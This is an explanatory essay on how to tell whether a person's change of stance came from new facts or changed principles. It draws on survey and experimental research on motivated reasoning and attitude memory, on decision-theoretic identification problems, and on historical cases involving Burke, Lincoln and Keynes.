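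Fuchs and colleagues doubted that their values questions only summed up people's views on particular policies. They pointed out that answers to these questions were more closely related to one another, and to views on specific policies, than those views were to each other. But this would also be true if the answers were a kind of average of an economist's policy views, since an average is usually more closely related to each of its parts than the parts are to one another. They admitted that it was hard to devise a test to settle this.

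The survey also measures values better than it measures estimates. To produce the percentages in the table, Fuchs and colleagues combined four closely related values questions into one score, while each estimate came from a single question that people could interpret in different ways. When they asked public economists what share of household wealth the richest 1% owned, the middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 50%, partly because the economists disagreed about whether to count pensions. Such confusion weakens the measured relationship between estimates and stances, so factual beliefs may matter more than the survey suggests.

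Fuchs and colleagues also asked for estimates on only a small selection of the factual beliefs that might matter. They suggested that economists may favor redistribution because of its expected effects on crime, family stability or political harmony. In the survey, an economist who wants more equality only because she thinks it reduces crime would appear to disagree with her colleagues about values, even though evidence about crime could change her mind.

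One small experiment within the survey hints that facts can influence people's stances even when they learn nothing new. Half of the labor economists answered the policy questions first, and the other half gave their estimates first. The order made no clear difference to their views on five of the six proposals. But those who gave their estimates first were less willing to raise welfare payments to poor families, perhaps because they were thinking more about the costs.

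A one-time survey can show how people's stances, values and estimates are related, but not what would happen if one of them changed. An economist whose stance matches her values might still abandon that stance after a convincing study. Fuchs and colleagues did not ask the economists what kind of evidence would change their views, but recommended that future surveys do so.

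## Do people adjust their facts and principles to fit a conclusion?

The economists in Fuchs and colleagues' survey may have based their stances on their estimates. Or they may have chosen their stances first and then found estimates to support them, which would be motivated reasoning.

Someone who says "same principles, new facts" means that a new factual belief changed her stance. Researchers have tested several rival explanations. She may have changed her view of the facts because her values had changed, chosen a principle to suit the case, taken her values from her party, or forgotten what she used to think.

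### Factual beliefs that follow values

In 2015, Nebraska's legislators overrode their governor's veto and banned the death penalty. Supporters of the ban said the penalty was immoral and failed to deter crime. The governor said it fitted Catholic teaching and kept the public safe. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto point out that neither side admitted to any trade-off.

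In the Pew survey, supporters of the death penalty were about three times as likely as opponents to think that it deters crime. This is suspicious because whether murderers deserve to die has no obvious bearing on whether executions deter other people.

*What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) looked for the same pattern on four issues: capital punishment, forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and the promotion of condoms in sex education. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, 1,567 visitors to a psychology website rated how wrong each practice would be even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its costs and benefits. The more wrong they thought a practice was, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected. For example, people who thought condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy tended to doubt that condoms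 did prevent it.

The link was stronger among people with strong moral convictions and among those who considered themselves well informed. It was also stronger among conservatives. But Dan Kahan of the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group values affect views of risk, notes that this difference was modest and that liberals showed the link too.

One objection is that participants may have thought condom education was wrong because they expected it to fail. Their moral and factual beliefs would then match without any motivated reasoning. The words "even if" were supposed to rule this out, much as Sen's test does, but participants may not have taken them seriously.

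In an experiment, Liu and Ditto measured people's beliefs about capital punishment before and after they read an essay arguing that it was inherently right or inherently wrong. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other cost or benefit. People who read that capital punishment was wrong came to see it as more immoral. They also came to think that it prevented less crime and killed more innocent people. The other essay had the opposite effects.

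Under Bradley and List's multiplication rule, a purely moral argument should leave purely factual beliefs unchanged, so these readers were not keeping their moral and factual beliefs separate. They might defend this by saying that wrong policies usually turn out badly. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, since they answered the same questions before and after the essay. The experiment is still good evidence that a moral argument can change what people say about the facts.

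Barron, Becker and Huck (2022), in *Motivated Political Reasoning*, found a similar effect without giving people any arguments. In an online experiment with a US sample, one group estimated how likely six factual statements were to be true, such as that animals feel less pain than humans. Another group said how far they agreed with six related value statements, such as that it is wrong to eat animals, before making the same estimates. In this second group, people on the left and the right had each moved toward the average view in their own party. The shift was nearly as large as the original gap between left and right, but the average estimates were almost the same in both groups because the two sides moved in opposite directions.

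Money had no such effect in a study by Barron and colleagues, which asked some participants for their beliefs and values on the same screen as a decision about donating to related charities. Someone who wanted to keep the money could have made this easier by deciding that animals feel little pain, but people's answers didn't change. The value questions may have worked by reminding people which side they were on. If so, some may have reported their party's view more faithfully without believing it any more than before.

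People can't reliably tell from how sure they feel whether they are reasoning this way. Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgements without making them more accurate. Not everyone thinks such reasoning is a fault. In three studies reported in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for a belief that the evidence didn't support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent. People who think this way can let their values shape their beliefs without violating their own principles.

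The decision table for the death penalty shows how this could mislead the woman about her change of mind. Suppose again that each execution comes to count −2 for her instead of −1, but that this change also helps lower her credence in deterrence from 0.6 to 0.4.

| What changed | Value of retaining the penalty | Stance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10(3 × 0.6 − 1) = +8 | Supports |
| Only her credence | 10(3 × 0.4 − 1) = +2 | Supports |
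| Only her values | 10(3 × 0.6 − 2) = −2 | Opposes |
| Both | 10(3 × 0.4 − 2) = −8 | Opposes |

The change in her values was enough to reverse her stance on the death penalty, but her new doubts about deterrence were not. She can easily describe those doubts, though, and may not have noticed that executions trouble her more. If she says she changed her mind about deterrence, she is telling the truth, but she is wrong to think that this is why she now opposes the death penalty.

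### Principles chosen to fit the case

People can also keep the same factual beliefs and change which principle they apply. Consequentialists judge acts by their results, while deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Most people find both ideas appealing, so someone who wants to defend a conclusion can often find a respectable principle that supports it.

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues first asked 238 students which facts about a person should matter when deciding whether to harm them for the greater good. Of these students, 87% said race should not matter, and 87% said the same about nationality.

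They then gave other students a story in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version the victim was Tyrone Payton, and his death saved members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was Chip Ellsworth III, and his death saved members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The story never mentioned race, but the researchers expected readers to assume that Tyrone was Black and Chip was White. Participants judged the act and also rated general statements, for example that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save a larger number. Liberals gave more consequentialist answers when the victim was Chip.

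| Scenario | Participants | What varied | Who answered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 88 students | The victim's name | Liberals |
| Overcrowded lifeboat | 176 students and members of the public | The victim's name | Liberals |
| Both versions of the trolley | 38 students | Which version came first | Liberals |
| Attack that kills civilians in Iraq | 144 students | Whether Americans killed Iraqis or Iraqis killed Americans | Conservatives |
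| The same attack, after a word puzzle | 92 students | The same, and whether the puzzle used patriotic or multicultural words | People who had seen patriotic words were readier to accept Iraqi deaths |

Among the students who read both versions of the trolley story, liberals' answers to the first version depended on who the victim was. But they then gave almost the same answers to the second version, and all 38 students wrote that race should not affect such decisions. The liberals seem to have adopted a principle that suited the first case and then applied it to the next one. A liberal who read about Chip first would feel principled, because she approved of sacrificing Tyrone on the same grounds. She could not see that she would probably have chosen a different principle if she had read about Tyrone first.

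These studies have some weaknesses. Uhlmann and colleagues combined people's ratings of the act with their ratings of the general statements, so some liberals may have judged Tyrone's death more harshly without changing their principles much. In the study with both versions, the reported statistics seem to treat each student's two nearly identical answers as independent, almost as if there were 76 students instead of 38. The word-puzzle result was barely statistically significant, and other researchers have failed to reproduce many effects of this kind. The average participant in the trolley studies was left of center, so the more conservative students were mostly moderates, and their evenhandedness is weak evidence about committed conservatives.

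*What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) calls the selective use of such rules "motivated deontology" and gives an example from the US Senate. In 2013 the Democratic majority stopped the minority from using the filibuster to block most judicial nominees, and Republicans objected that the minority had a fundamental right to oppose them. By 2017 the Republicans were in the majority and extended the change to Supreme Court nominees, and the Democrats objected. Each party defended both of its positions by appealing to general principles, but its view of minority rights matched its own interests each time. A Republican could reply that the situation was different in 2017 because the Democrats had already broken with the old practice, but that doesn't explain why both parties' views followed this pattern.

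### Arguing for a principle you rejected

If people choose their principles carefully and remember them, they should notice when someone switches one for its opposite. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this with a magic trick. The researchers asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email.

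The researchers had printed some of the statements on a slip of paper and glued it lightly to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and came off the page, uncovering statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now appeared to have strongly agreed that such an action is not permissible. The researchers then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

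Participants caught 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including cases where they said only afterward that something had seemed wrong. Overall, 69% missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged how far each explanation agreed or disagreed with the statement. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once.

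People noticed a reversal more often when they had given a strong answer, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their answer was at the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. People were also no better at noticing a reversed principle than a reversed opinion about a current issue, which counts against the idea that a person would surely notice if one of her principles changed.

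However, the participants had good evidence for their mistaken belief, because they were looking at their own marks on the page. It is reasonable to trust such a record over a vague memory of filling in a form, and people who did notice usually assumed that they had misread the question. Many of the statements also have good arguments on both sides. For example, one principle was about whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. A person can have a view on that and still argue for the other side.

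The trick does show that people can give fluent, apparently sincere reasons for a position they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. So the woman's ability to explain her opposition to the death penalty well is not strong evidence that her reasons led her to it.

The Choice Blindness Lab, the Swedish group behind the survey, reports that it has since used the method to study political attitudes, and that false feedback about people's past choices can change their later preferences. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that people's political attitudes were still closer to the false answers a week later. Replications by other groups would make these results more convincing.

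### Values that follow a party

Someone might keep her party and change her values to match it. In *Source Cues, Partisan Identities, and Political Value Expression*, Goren, Federico and Kittilson (2009) found that linking equal opportunity, self-reliance, moral traditionalism or moral tolerance to a political party changed how strongly people said they supported that value. Links to the party people opposed had more influence than links to their own.

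People may change what they say about a value without changing the value itself. For example, a Republican who hears that Democrats favor equal opportunity may start to think of Democratic policies such as affirmative action. He could then express less support for "equal opportunity" because he now understands the words differently.

Panel studies are better suited to finding lasting changes, but their results conflict. James McCann's *Electoral Choices and Core Value Change* (1997) found that Americans' values moved toward those of the candidate they had voted for in the 1992 presidential election. But *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, by Geoffrey Evans and Anja Neundorf, used a British panel that ran from 1991 to 2007 and found that people's views on equality and free enterprise were more stable than their party loyalties. Those views also predicted later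 changes in party loyalty much better than party loyalty predicted later changes in the views.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences between countries, elections and ways of measuring values. Kim (2023) also calls the evidence on political values mixed, and argues that a change in nonpolitical values would be better evidence of a party's influence. In the Niskanen Center's *How political values and social influence drive polarization*, the political scientist Robert Lupton says that core values are more durable than opinions on issues such as government spending. He attributes much of the growing match between Americans' ideology and their party since 1988 to people with conservative values. This fits the idea that people choose a party to suit their values, though a growing match alone can't show which came first for any particular person.

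A party's influence could easily go unnoticed. If the woman's party turned against the death penalty and this made her care less about retribution, she would probably explain her new stance by citing the party's arguments, which may well be about deterrence.

### Remembering the old view as the new one

A person has to remember what her principles were to know that they have stayed the same. In *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (1973), George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on several issues, including busing children to other schools for racial integration. Later they put the students into discussion groups with others who shared their view of busing. Each group included a student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared strong arguments for the other side.

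The arguments changed many students' minds. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not been in a discussion remembered their answers well, but those who had been persuaded remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. On average, the students who had originally favored busing recalled having opposed it.

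Gregory Markus found something similar over a much longer period in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (1986). In 1973, a panel of Americans gave their views on issues such as women's equality, the legalization of marijuana and the rights of people accused of crimes. In 1982, they gave their current views and tried to recall their earlier answers. The answers they recalled were closer to their 1982 views than to their actual 1973 answers.

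People seem to infer their old view partly from their current one, assuming they haven't changed much. That assumption is usually sensible, given Vaisey and Kiley's evidence that most changes in people's answers don't last. But it is wrong when people have really changed their minds, which is when they most need an accurate memory.

The same thing happens with factual beliefs. In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change* (2018), Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams asked students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. In a later session, the students read a text arguing for one side. Those whose text contradicted their belief were more likely to change it. Students also tended to remember their original beliefs as closer to their new ones than they had been.

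Even if people forget both kinds of change, the woman might remember only the change in her view of deterrence because a factual belief often changes at a particular moment, such as when someone reads a study, whereas a principle may change too slowly to leave such a memory. Suppose that fifteen years ago she thought the death penalty deterred murder and that murderers deserved to die. Her belief in retribution gradually faded as she got older, and she never had a reason to tell anyone. Then she read about deterrence and turned against executions.

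She remembers the study clearly but not her old principle, so she assumes it was the same as her current one and concludes that she only ever supported executions to save lives. She therefore thinks that only the facts have changed. In fact, her principle has changed. If she had read the same study fifteen years ago, she would have gone on supporting executions, as the man does.

### Changing with the people around you

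Some reversals don't follow the usual kind of new evidence. The Public Religion Research Institute asked white evangelical Protestants in the United States whether a politician who behaves immorally in private can still behave ethically in public office. The share who said yes rose from 30% in 2011 to 72% in October 2016, when Donald Trump was the Republican candidate for president. It is hard to think of any discovery about politicians' private lives that would explain this change.

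People who adjust their beliefs, and even their principles, to fit a conclusion may be responding to social signals, often without noticing, rather than being hypocritical. They learn most of what they know from others, and few have the time or training to check the research on deterrence, vaccines or trade themselves. It therefore makes sense for them to pay attention to what people they trust think. When those people change their views, they have some reason to change their own.

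This explanation also relies on the idea that people may not store most of their opinions as fixed entries to look up. When asked for a view, they may partly construct it on the spot, using cues such as what they have said before and what people like them think. If the cues change, they will give a different answer, and it will feel no different from remembering. Hall and colleagues' participants behaved much like this when they took their own marks on the page as a guide to what they believed.

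A reversal without new evidence need not be hypocrisy, which means professing a standard one doesn't really accept. A person who has absorbed a new view from her friends does accept it, and if she has forgotten her old view, she isn't hiding anything. Her explanation of what changed may still be false, even if it is sincere.

Whether she is also being reasonable depends on how her friends reached their views. Suppose the woman's credence in deterrence is 0.6, and she hears that three friends have stopped believing in it. She thinks each friend would be twice as likely to stop believing in deterrence if it were not real. If the friends made up their minds independently, the odds in favor of deterrence fall from 1.5 to 1.5 / (2 × 2 × 2), or about 0.19. Her credence is then about 0.16, well below the one third at which she should turn against executions. But if all three were repeating the same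 commentator, whose opinion is no stronger evidence than one friend's, the odds fall only to 0.75. Her credence is then about 0.43, and she should go on supporting the penalty.

In the first case she could fairly say she had changed her view of the facts for a good reason, even though she hadn't read any studies. People who all follow the same party or news channel are more like the friends who repeat one commentator. They may treat a thousand people's agreement as a thousand pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

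Social signals about principles are harder to assess. If someone's thoughtful friends come to think that retribution is barbaric, that might be a reason for her to reconsider. But if she adopts their view, she has changed a principle, even if it was sensible to listen to them.

### How common are these mistakes?

These studies show that people can be sincerely wrong when they say that only the facts changed, but they don't show that people usually are. Most of the researchers set out to produce a particular effect, by forging people's answers, planting a persuasive student in a discussion or writing an essay that avoided the facts, so their results show what can happen under those conditions. Estimating how often it happens elsewhere would require a sample of ordinary reversals and an independent record of what caused each one, and none of these studies has both. Markus comes closest, because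 he knew what people had really said nine years earlier, but he didn't know why they had changed.

The evidence is stronger for some mistakes than for others. Students and adults misremembered their old views in studies that used different methods and covered periods from weeks to nine years. An essay experiment and a large experiment with a plan published in advance both support the claim that values influence factual beliefs. The evidence that people pick principles to suit the case comes mainly from small samples of students, and the panel studies of parties and values have had conflicting results.

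Participants in the Swedish park still caught nearly half of the reversals, and they caught a larger share when they had given a strong answer. Information experiments also show that people respond slightly to true facts, so a change in factual belief is sometimes the real cause of a change of mind. The woman's report that her principle stayed the same is therefore some evidence that it did. But it is weaker evidence than she likely thinks, because she would probably say the same thing just as sincerely if her principle had slowly changed.

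## How can one tell whether the facts or the principles changed?

The woman in the death penalty example can't rely on her memory to know whether she kept her principle, and other people have even less evidence. They can watch what she does, but she might do the same things whether her principle or her factual beliefs changed.

Let p be her credence that executions deter murder and c the amount that each execution counts against the penalty. Retaining the penalty is then worth 10(3p − c) to her. With c at 1, reading the study lowered p from 0.6 to 3/11, or about 0.27, and the value from +8 to about −1.8. If p had stayed at 0.6 but c had risen to 2, the value would have fallen to −2. She would oppose the penalty in both cases, and also after smaller changes in both p and c, say to 0.4 and 1.5.

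We can infer from her reversal only that c used to be less than 3p and is now more. Economists call this an identification problem, because many combinations of the unknown numbers fit the same observations.

Asking her for more detail may not help. Suppose a friend asks how many murders each execution would have to prevent, if deterrence is real, before she would support the penalty. Her answer will be c divided by p, which was about 1.7 at first. It would be about 3.7 after she read the study, or about 3.3 if executions came to trouble her twice as much. In either case the friend learns that the ratio has roughly doubled, but not whether c or p changed.

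A bet looks more promising, because its payoff depends on deterrence but it involves no executions. The friend could let her choose between $100 if researchers eventually prove that executions deter murder and $100 if they prove the opposite. She should choose the first if p is 0.6 and the second if p is 0.27. But this works only if $100 would be worth the same to her whichever way the research turned out.

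### Why more choices do not settle it

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990) that the difficulty is general. Let P(s) be a person's credence in a state s, and U(s, x) the utility of getting x in that state. Now choose any other credences Q that rule out none of the states she considers possible and add none that she rules out. Adjust the utilities to compensate:

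V(s, x) = U(s, x) × P(s) / Q(s)

Multiplying both sides by Q(s) gives Q(s) × V(s, x) = P(s) × U(s, x). Every act therefore has the same expected utility under Q and V as under P and U, so both accounts predict the same choices, including bets.

The woman who learned nothing now counts each execution as a loss of 2. Ten executions that prevent thirty murders are worth +10 to her, and ten that prevent none are worth −20. An observer who thinks her credence in deterrence has fallen to 0.3 can account for the same choices by doubling all the utilities in the state where executions deter murder and multiplying those in the other state by 4/7.

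| | If executions deter murder | If they do not | Value of retaining the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her real numbers | Credence 0.6, utility +10 | Credence 0.4, utility −20 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| The observer's numbers | Credence 0.3, utility +20 | Credence 0.7, utility about −11.4 | 6 − 8 = −2 |

These utilities were +20 and −10 before her reversal. The observer will therefore conclude that her values have hardly changed and that she has lost faith in deterrence, but she believes in it as much as ever.

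The observer's account is odd, though. It implies that an execution has a value of about −1.1 for her if executions don't deter anyone and −4 if they do. Savage assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state, which rules out such a difference. Under that assumption, a rich enough set of choices determines a single set of credences.

The assumption that a prize is worth the same whatever the facts turn out to be is usually sensible for a $100 bet on whether executions deter murder. It is less safe when the prize is an execution, since many people would mind an execution more if it saved nobody. Schervish and his colleagues also showed that the credences inferred from someone's bets can depend on which prizes the theorist treats as constant in value. In a simplified version of their example, the exchange rate will be either 100 or 150 yen to the dollar, and a man is indifferent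 between winning a dollar if it is 100 and winning a dollar if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to him at either rate, he considers the two rates equally likely. But if a yen is worth the same to him at either rate, the dollar is a prize of 100 yen in one case and 150 in the other, so his credence in the lower rate must be 0.6. We can't tell from his choices among bets which description is right.

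### Evidence beyond the choice itself

When people judge a reversal, they consider the choice itself along with what the person said beforehand, when she changed her mind, what else she changed her mind about, and how she acts when following her principle is inconvenient.

The most useful record is a statement from before the evidence came in. If the woman wrote to a friend last year that she would oppose executions if good studies found no deterrent effect, she can't have made up that condition afterward to excuse herself, and nobody has to trust her memory. The letter shows that she thought her support depended on deterrence. As Sen's asymmetry implies, it can't show that her underlying principle would survive every discovery. It also doesn't prove that the study changed her mind, because she may also have come to dislike executions in the meantime. Some conditions are worthless as evidence,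 such as a promise to reconsider once every criminologist in the world agrees. The lack of a letter means little, because few people write one.

Timing is better at ruling out an explanation than at confirming one. If she was already campaigning against executions in March, a study she first read in June didn't cause her reversal. If she read the study first, it may have been the cause, but so may anything else that happened that spring. The evidence just before a reversal can also be weak. If she reads three studies, each only one and a half times as likely to find no effect if executions don't deter as if they do, her credence that they deter falls from 0.6 to 0.5, then to 0.4, then to about 0.31. She should switch at one third, which she passes only after the third study, so a friend who noticed only that study would think she had overreacted.

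Her other opinions can show more directly whether her factual beliefs or her principles changed. At a credence of 0.6, she expects 18 more murders if the state abolishes the penalty than if it carries out ten executions, and at 0.27 she expects about 8 more.

| Question | If only her credence fell | If only her values changed |
|---|---|---|
| Should the state keep the death penalty? | No | No |
| If the state abolishes it, does it need many more police to prevent extra murders? | Much less than she used to think | As much as she used to think |
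| Should the state send a suspect to a country that executes people in secret, where no one could be deterred? | Her view is the same as before | She is more opposed than before |

This comparison still assumes that a murder is equally bad to her whether or not executions deter, but hardly anyone would dispute that. A bigger problem is that people don't work out everything that follows from a new belief. If she still wants the extra police, she may have changed her values, or she may not have thought about the police since she read the study.

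Applying a principle when it is inconvenient is evidence that she holds it. If she cares about innocent lives, as she says, she should be willing to support executions again when better research finds a strong deterrent effect, even if all her new friends oppose them. But this wouldn't show that she held the same principle before. The liberals who read both trolley stories also applied their principle consistently, after apparently picking it to suit the first. Failing to apply a principle isn't conclusive either, since people often act against standards they sincerely hold.

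### Burke on America and France

Edmund Burke, a member of the British Parliament, defended the American colonists in the 1770s, but in 1790 he furiously attacked the French revolutionaries in *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. Many of his fellow Whigs, who had also sympathized with the Americans, thought he had betrayed his principles. Burke replied in 1791 with *An Appeal from the New to the Old Whigs*. Writing about himself in the third person, he reported the charge that "by one book he has disgraced the whole tenor of his life" and asked whether the book contradicted his earlier principles.

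Burke had never supported the French Revolution, so opposing it wasn't a reversal. His critics disputed whether a single principle could have led him to support the American Revolution and oppose the French one.

Much of Burke's defense consists of factual claims about France. He alleged that the revolutionaries had driven many members out of the National Assembly by threatening to have them murdered, which gave the rest a false majority. He said they had taken people's property and then offered compensation only to those who swore an oath, knowing that their victims would refuse, and that they were stirring up revolts in neighboring countries. If all this was true, a friend of liberty had good reason to oppose them. Burke thought that most of the revolution's English admirers were ignorant of the facts, and that anyone who still admired it after the facts were fully exposed would be a bad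 man and not just a mistaken politician. He was proposing to judge whether they shared his values by how they reacted to the evidence. But some of them might have accepted his facts and still thought the revolution would do more good than harm, and others might reasonably have doubted his facts.

Burke argued in the same work that the American colonists had been on the defensive, protecting established rights against a new attempt to tax them, much as the English had resisted James II in 1688. He thought the French were demolishing an old constitution to put a theory into practice. If his account is right, he had been defending inherited liberties all along, and the Whigs had mistaken this for a general enthusiasm for revolutions.

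Burke's statements from the 1770s support him. In a speech on American taxation in 1774, he declined to discuss the colonists' abstract rights and said of such distinctions, "I hate the very sound of them." He can't have said this to excuse his views on a revolution that began fifteen years later. The timing of his opposition to the revolution also fits his account, though loosely. In August 1789 he wrote to a friend that the English did not know whether to blame or applaud the French. A crowd then forced the royal family to move from Versailles to Paris, and the Assembly took over the Church's property. By early 1790 he was firmly hostile, three years before the mass executions of 1793 and 1794 that many readers now associate with the revolution, so he can't have been reacting to them.

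Burke's position was inconvenient, since he lost his place in his party and his friendship with Charles James Fox, its leader in the House of Commons. But his enemies could answer that his position pleased the king, and that Burke accepted a government pension in 1794.

E. J. Payne, who edited Burke's works in the nineteenth century, complains in Liberty Fund's *Burke and the American Revolution* that party loyalty led Liberals to forget how consistent Burke had been. In Liberty Fund's *Burke and the French Revolution II*, he claims a fundamental unity for Burke's opinions but stops short of calling them fully consistent. One way to reconcile these judgements is to suppose that Burke always wanted both liberty and order, and that events in France led him to give order more weight. In that case, the facts he listed about the Assembly would be only part of the explanation.

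### Churchill's defense of inconsistency

Burke is the main example in "Consistency in Politics", an essay Winston Churchill included in a 1932 collection. The subject was personal for Churchill, who had left the Conservatives for the Liberals in 1904 and returned two decades later. He compared a statesman to someone who keeps a ship level by leaning first to one side and then to the other. The statesman's arguments on the two occasions may contradict each other, but their purpose is the same. Churchill thought the problems Burke faced had changed enormously. In a passage quoted by National Review, he described the Burke of Liberty and the Burke of Authority as "the same man pursuing the same ends".

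The comparison with a ship works as long as the passengers can see for themselves which way the ship is tilting. If their only evidence of a tilt is that the statesman has moved, they can't tell whether he is steadying the ship or just wants to go to the other side. The ideals of society and government that Churchill attributes to Burke are also so broad that almost any politician could claim to have kept them. "Defend inherited liberties" is a more useful description of his aim, because it would have ruled out supporting the French Assembly if Burke's account of it was right.

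Churchill discussed changes of heart separately from this kind of inconsistency. An earlier defense, in The Spectator (1906), was less careful. William Gladstone's government gave the Boers of the Transvaal back their self-government in 1881 after a short war, and Lord Salisbury's government went to war with them in 1899. The Spectator argued that a man could properly support both policies, because either the facts had changed or he had studied them more fully. But he might also have changed his mind because he had come to care more about the British Empire and less about the Boers' independence.

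### Lincoln's letter to Greeley

Abraham Lincoln seems to have set out the conditions for changing his policy before he changed it. On August 20, 1862, during the American Civil War, the newspaper editor Horace Greeley criticized him in an open letter for not enforcing a new law that would free some slaves. Lincoln replied two days later, in *Letter in Reply to Horace Greeley on Slavery and the Union*, that his "paramount object" was to save the Union, and that he would free all, some or none of the slaves, depending on which would achieve this. He promised to do more or less about slavery as his beliefs about its effect on the war changed, and to "adopt new views so fast as they shall appear to be true views".

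A month later he announced that he would free the slaves in areas still in rebellion. Anyone who read only the letter and the announcement would think he had stated a principle, waited for the facts and then acted on them.

Lincoln had already made his decision when he wrote to Greeley. He had shown his cabinet a draft of the Emancipation Proclamation a month earlier, according to the introduction to Teaching American History's edition of the *Letter to Horace Greeley*. The historian Matthew Pinsker adds that Lincoln had secretly concluded that he could save the Union only by issuing the proclamation after the next major victory. Lincoln may have described his reasons accurately to Greeley, but he was not predicting how he would respond to future evidence.

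Better evidence comes from the year before, in September 1861, when Lincoln made General John C. Frémont withdraw an order freeing the slaves of rebels in Missouri. He explained in a private letter that Frémont had exceeded his authority and that the order might have driven Kentucky out of the Union. So Lincoln was already judging emancipation partly by its effect on the Union at a time when he expected that effect to be bad.

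At the end of his reply to Greeley, Lincoln distinguished this official purpose from his "personal wish" that everyone everywhere could be free. Once he thought emancipation would help win the war, his duty and his wish both favored it, which makes his motives harder to identify. An observer has to look for cases where they conflicted. The final proclamation of January 1863 did not apply to loyal slave states such as Kentucky, or to some Confederate areas that the Union army already held. Lincoln wanted the people enslaved there to be free too, so his view of his official duty must have limited what he did. But his wish may still have influenced him, for instance by making him more willing to believe that emancipation would help the army.

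Lincoln may also have thought he would never have to choose between saving the Union and ending slavery. According to the historian David Donald, whom Pinsker quotes, Lincoln had long believed that slavery would die out if it could not spread, so a war to keep the slave states in the Union would eventually end it. When Lincoln wrote that he would save the Union without freeing any slave if he could, he was perhaps assuming that slavery was doomed anyway. To know how he ranked the two goals, Greeley would have had to ask whether he would save the Union if that meant preserving slavery forever.

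### Keynes on free trade

Unlike Burke, the British economist John Maynard Keynes did not claim that his outlook had stayed the same. In 1933 he gave a lecture in Dublin, during what Conversable Economist's *Keynes free trade and the nationalist impulse* (2025) describes as a trade war between Ireland and the United Kingdom. In the version published as *National Self-Sufficiency* in The Yale Review, he recalled that he had grown up respecting free trade "almost as a part of the moral law". As late as 1923 he had written that nobody who understood free trade's fundamental truths could dispute them.

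Ten years later he still didn't dispute them, but he had come to favor more national self-sufficiency. He attributed this partly to a change in his economic theory but mainly to "my hopes and fears and preoccupations".

If "mainly" is right, the change was mostly not about facts. But the reasons he gave are mixed.

| Keynes's reason | What had changed |
|---|---|
| Most countries can now mass-produce most goods about equally well, so specializing gains them less | The world |
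| A tariff might reduce British unemployment a little | His economic theory |
| The struggle for foreign markets may endanger peace instead of protecting it | His view of the facts |
| Governments should stop judging every project by whether it pays | His standard for public policy |

Even "hopes and fears" are partly beliefs, because someone who fears a war thinks one might happen. Keynes may also have known about some of these considerations for years before they began to preoccupy him, as with Dietrich and List's salient features.

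Keynes wrote that self-sufficiency might be becoming "a luxury which we can afford, if we happen to want it". Suppose it once cost Britain 10 units of prosperity and he valued its other advantages at 6. He would have rejected it. He would accept it if the cost fell to 4, or if he came to value the advantages at 12. Keynes thought the cost had fallen and people wanted the advantages more, but he didn't try to work out whether either change alone would have been enough.

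He wrote that he and his contemporaries were so committed to peace that a free trader who could show that free trade promoted it "would soon recapture our support". He also warned that if the new economic experiments silenced critics as Stalin had, he would soon return to his nineteenth-century ideals. Both statements show which values he put above self-sufficiency. He also criticized countries moving in the direction he favored. He thought that Ireland was too small to be self-sufficient except at great cost, and that some of the plans under discussion there might be ruinous.

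Keynes's change of mind about a tariff in 1931 is easier to trace to the facts. He proposed the tariff in March, when Britain was on the gold standard and could not let the pound fall. Britain left the gold standard that September, and he withdrew the proposal within days because a cheaper pound would help British producers in much the same way. Leaving the gold standard directly affected his reason for wanting a tariff, and it happened just before he changed his mind. It is hard to see what new value could have moved him that week.

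That November, in the preface to *Essays in Persuasion*, Keynes (1931) wrote that hardly anyone in England still believed in the prewar gold standard. He credited this mostly to "the irresistible pressure of events" and less to the slow weakening of old prejudices. But people can change their opinions after an event without learning much from it. Some of the English may have turned against the gold standard because it had failed, and others because the government had already abandoned it.

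### Who said "When the facts change, I change my mind"?

People who change their position often quote a retort attributed to Keynes: "When the facts change, I change my mind ..." Nobody has found it in his writings or speeches. Donald Moggridge, an expert on Keynes, told the journalist Jason Zweig that there was no evidence for it, and Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky believed it was apocryphal.

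The earliest version of the retort cited in Quote Investigator's *When the Facts Change, I Change My Mind* (2011) comes from the American economist Paul Samuelson. Asked in a December 1970 television interview how much inflation was acceptable, Samuelson said that he had called 5% tolerable in the first edition of his textbook, then lowered the figure to 3% and later 2%, and that a news agency had criticized him as indecisive. He said, "Well when events change, I change my mind. What do you do?" In 1978 he attributed a similar remark to Keynes, who had died in 1946. Samuelson may have been repeating something he had heard about Keynes, or he may have credited Keynes with his own joke.

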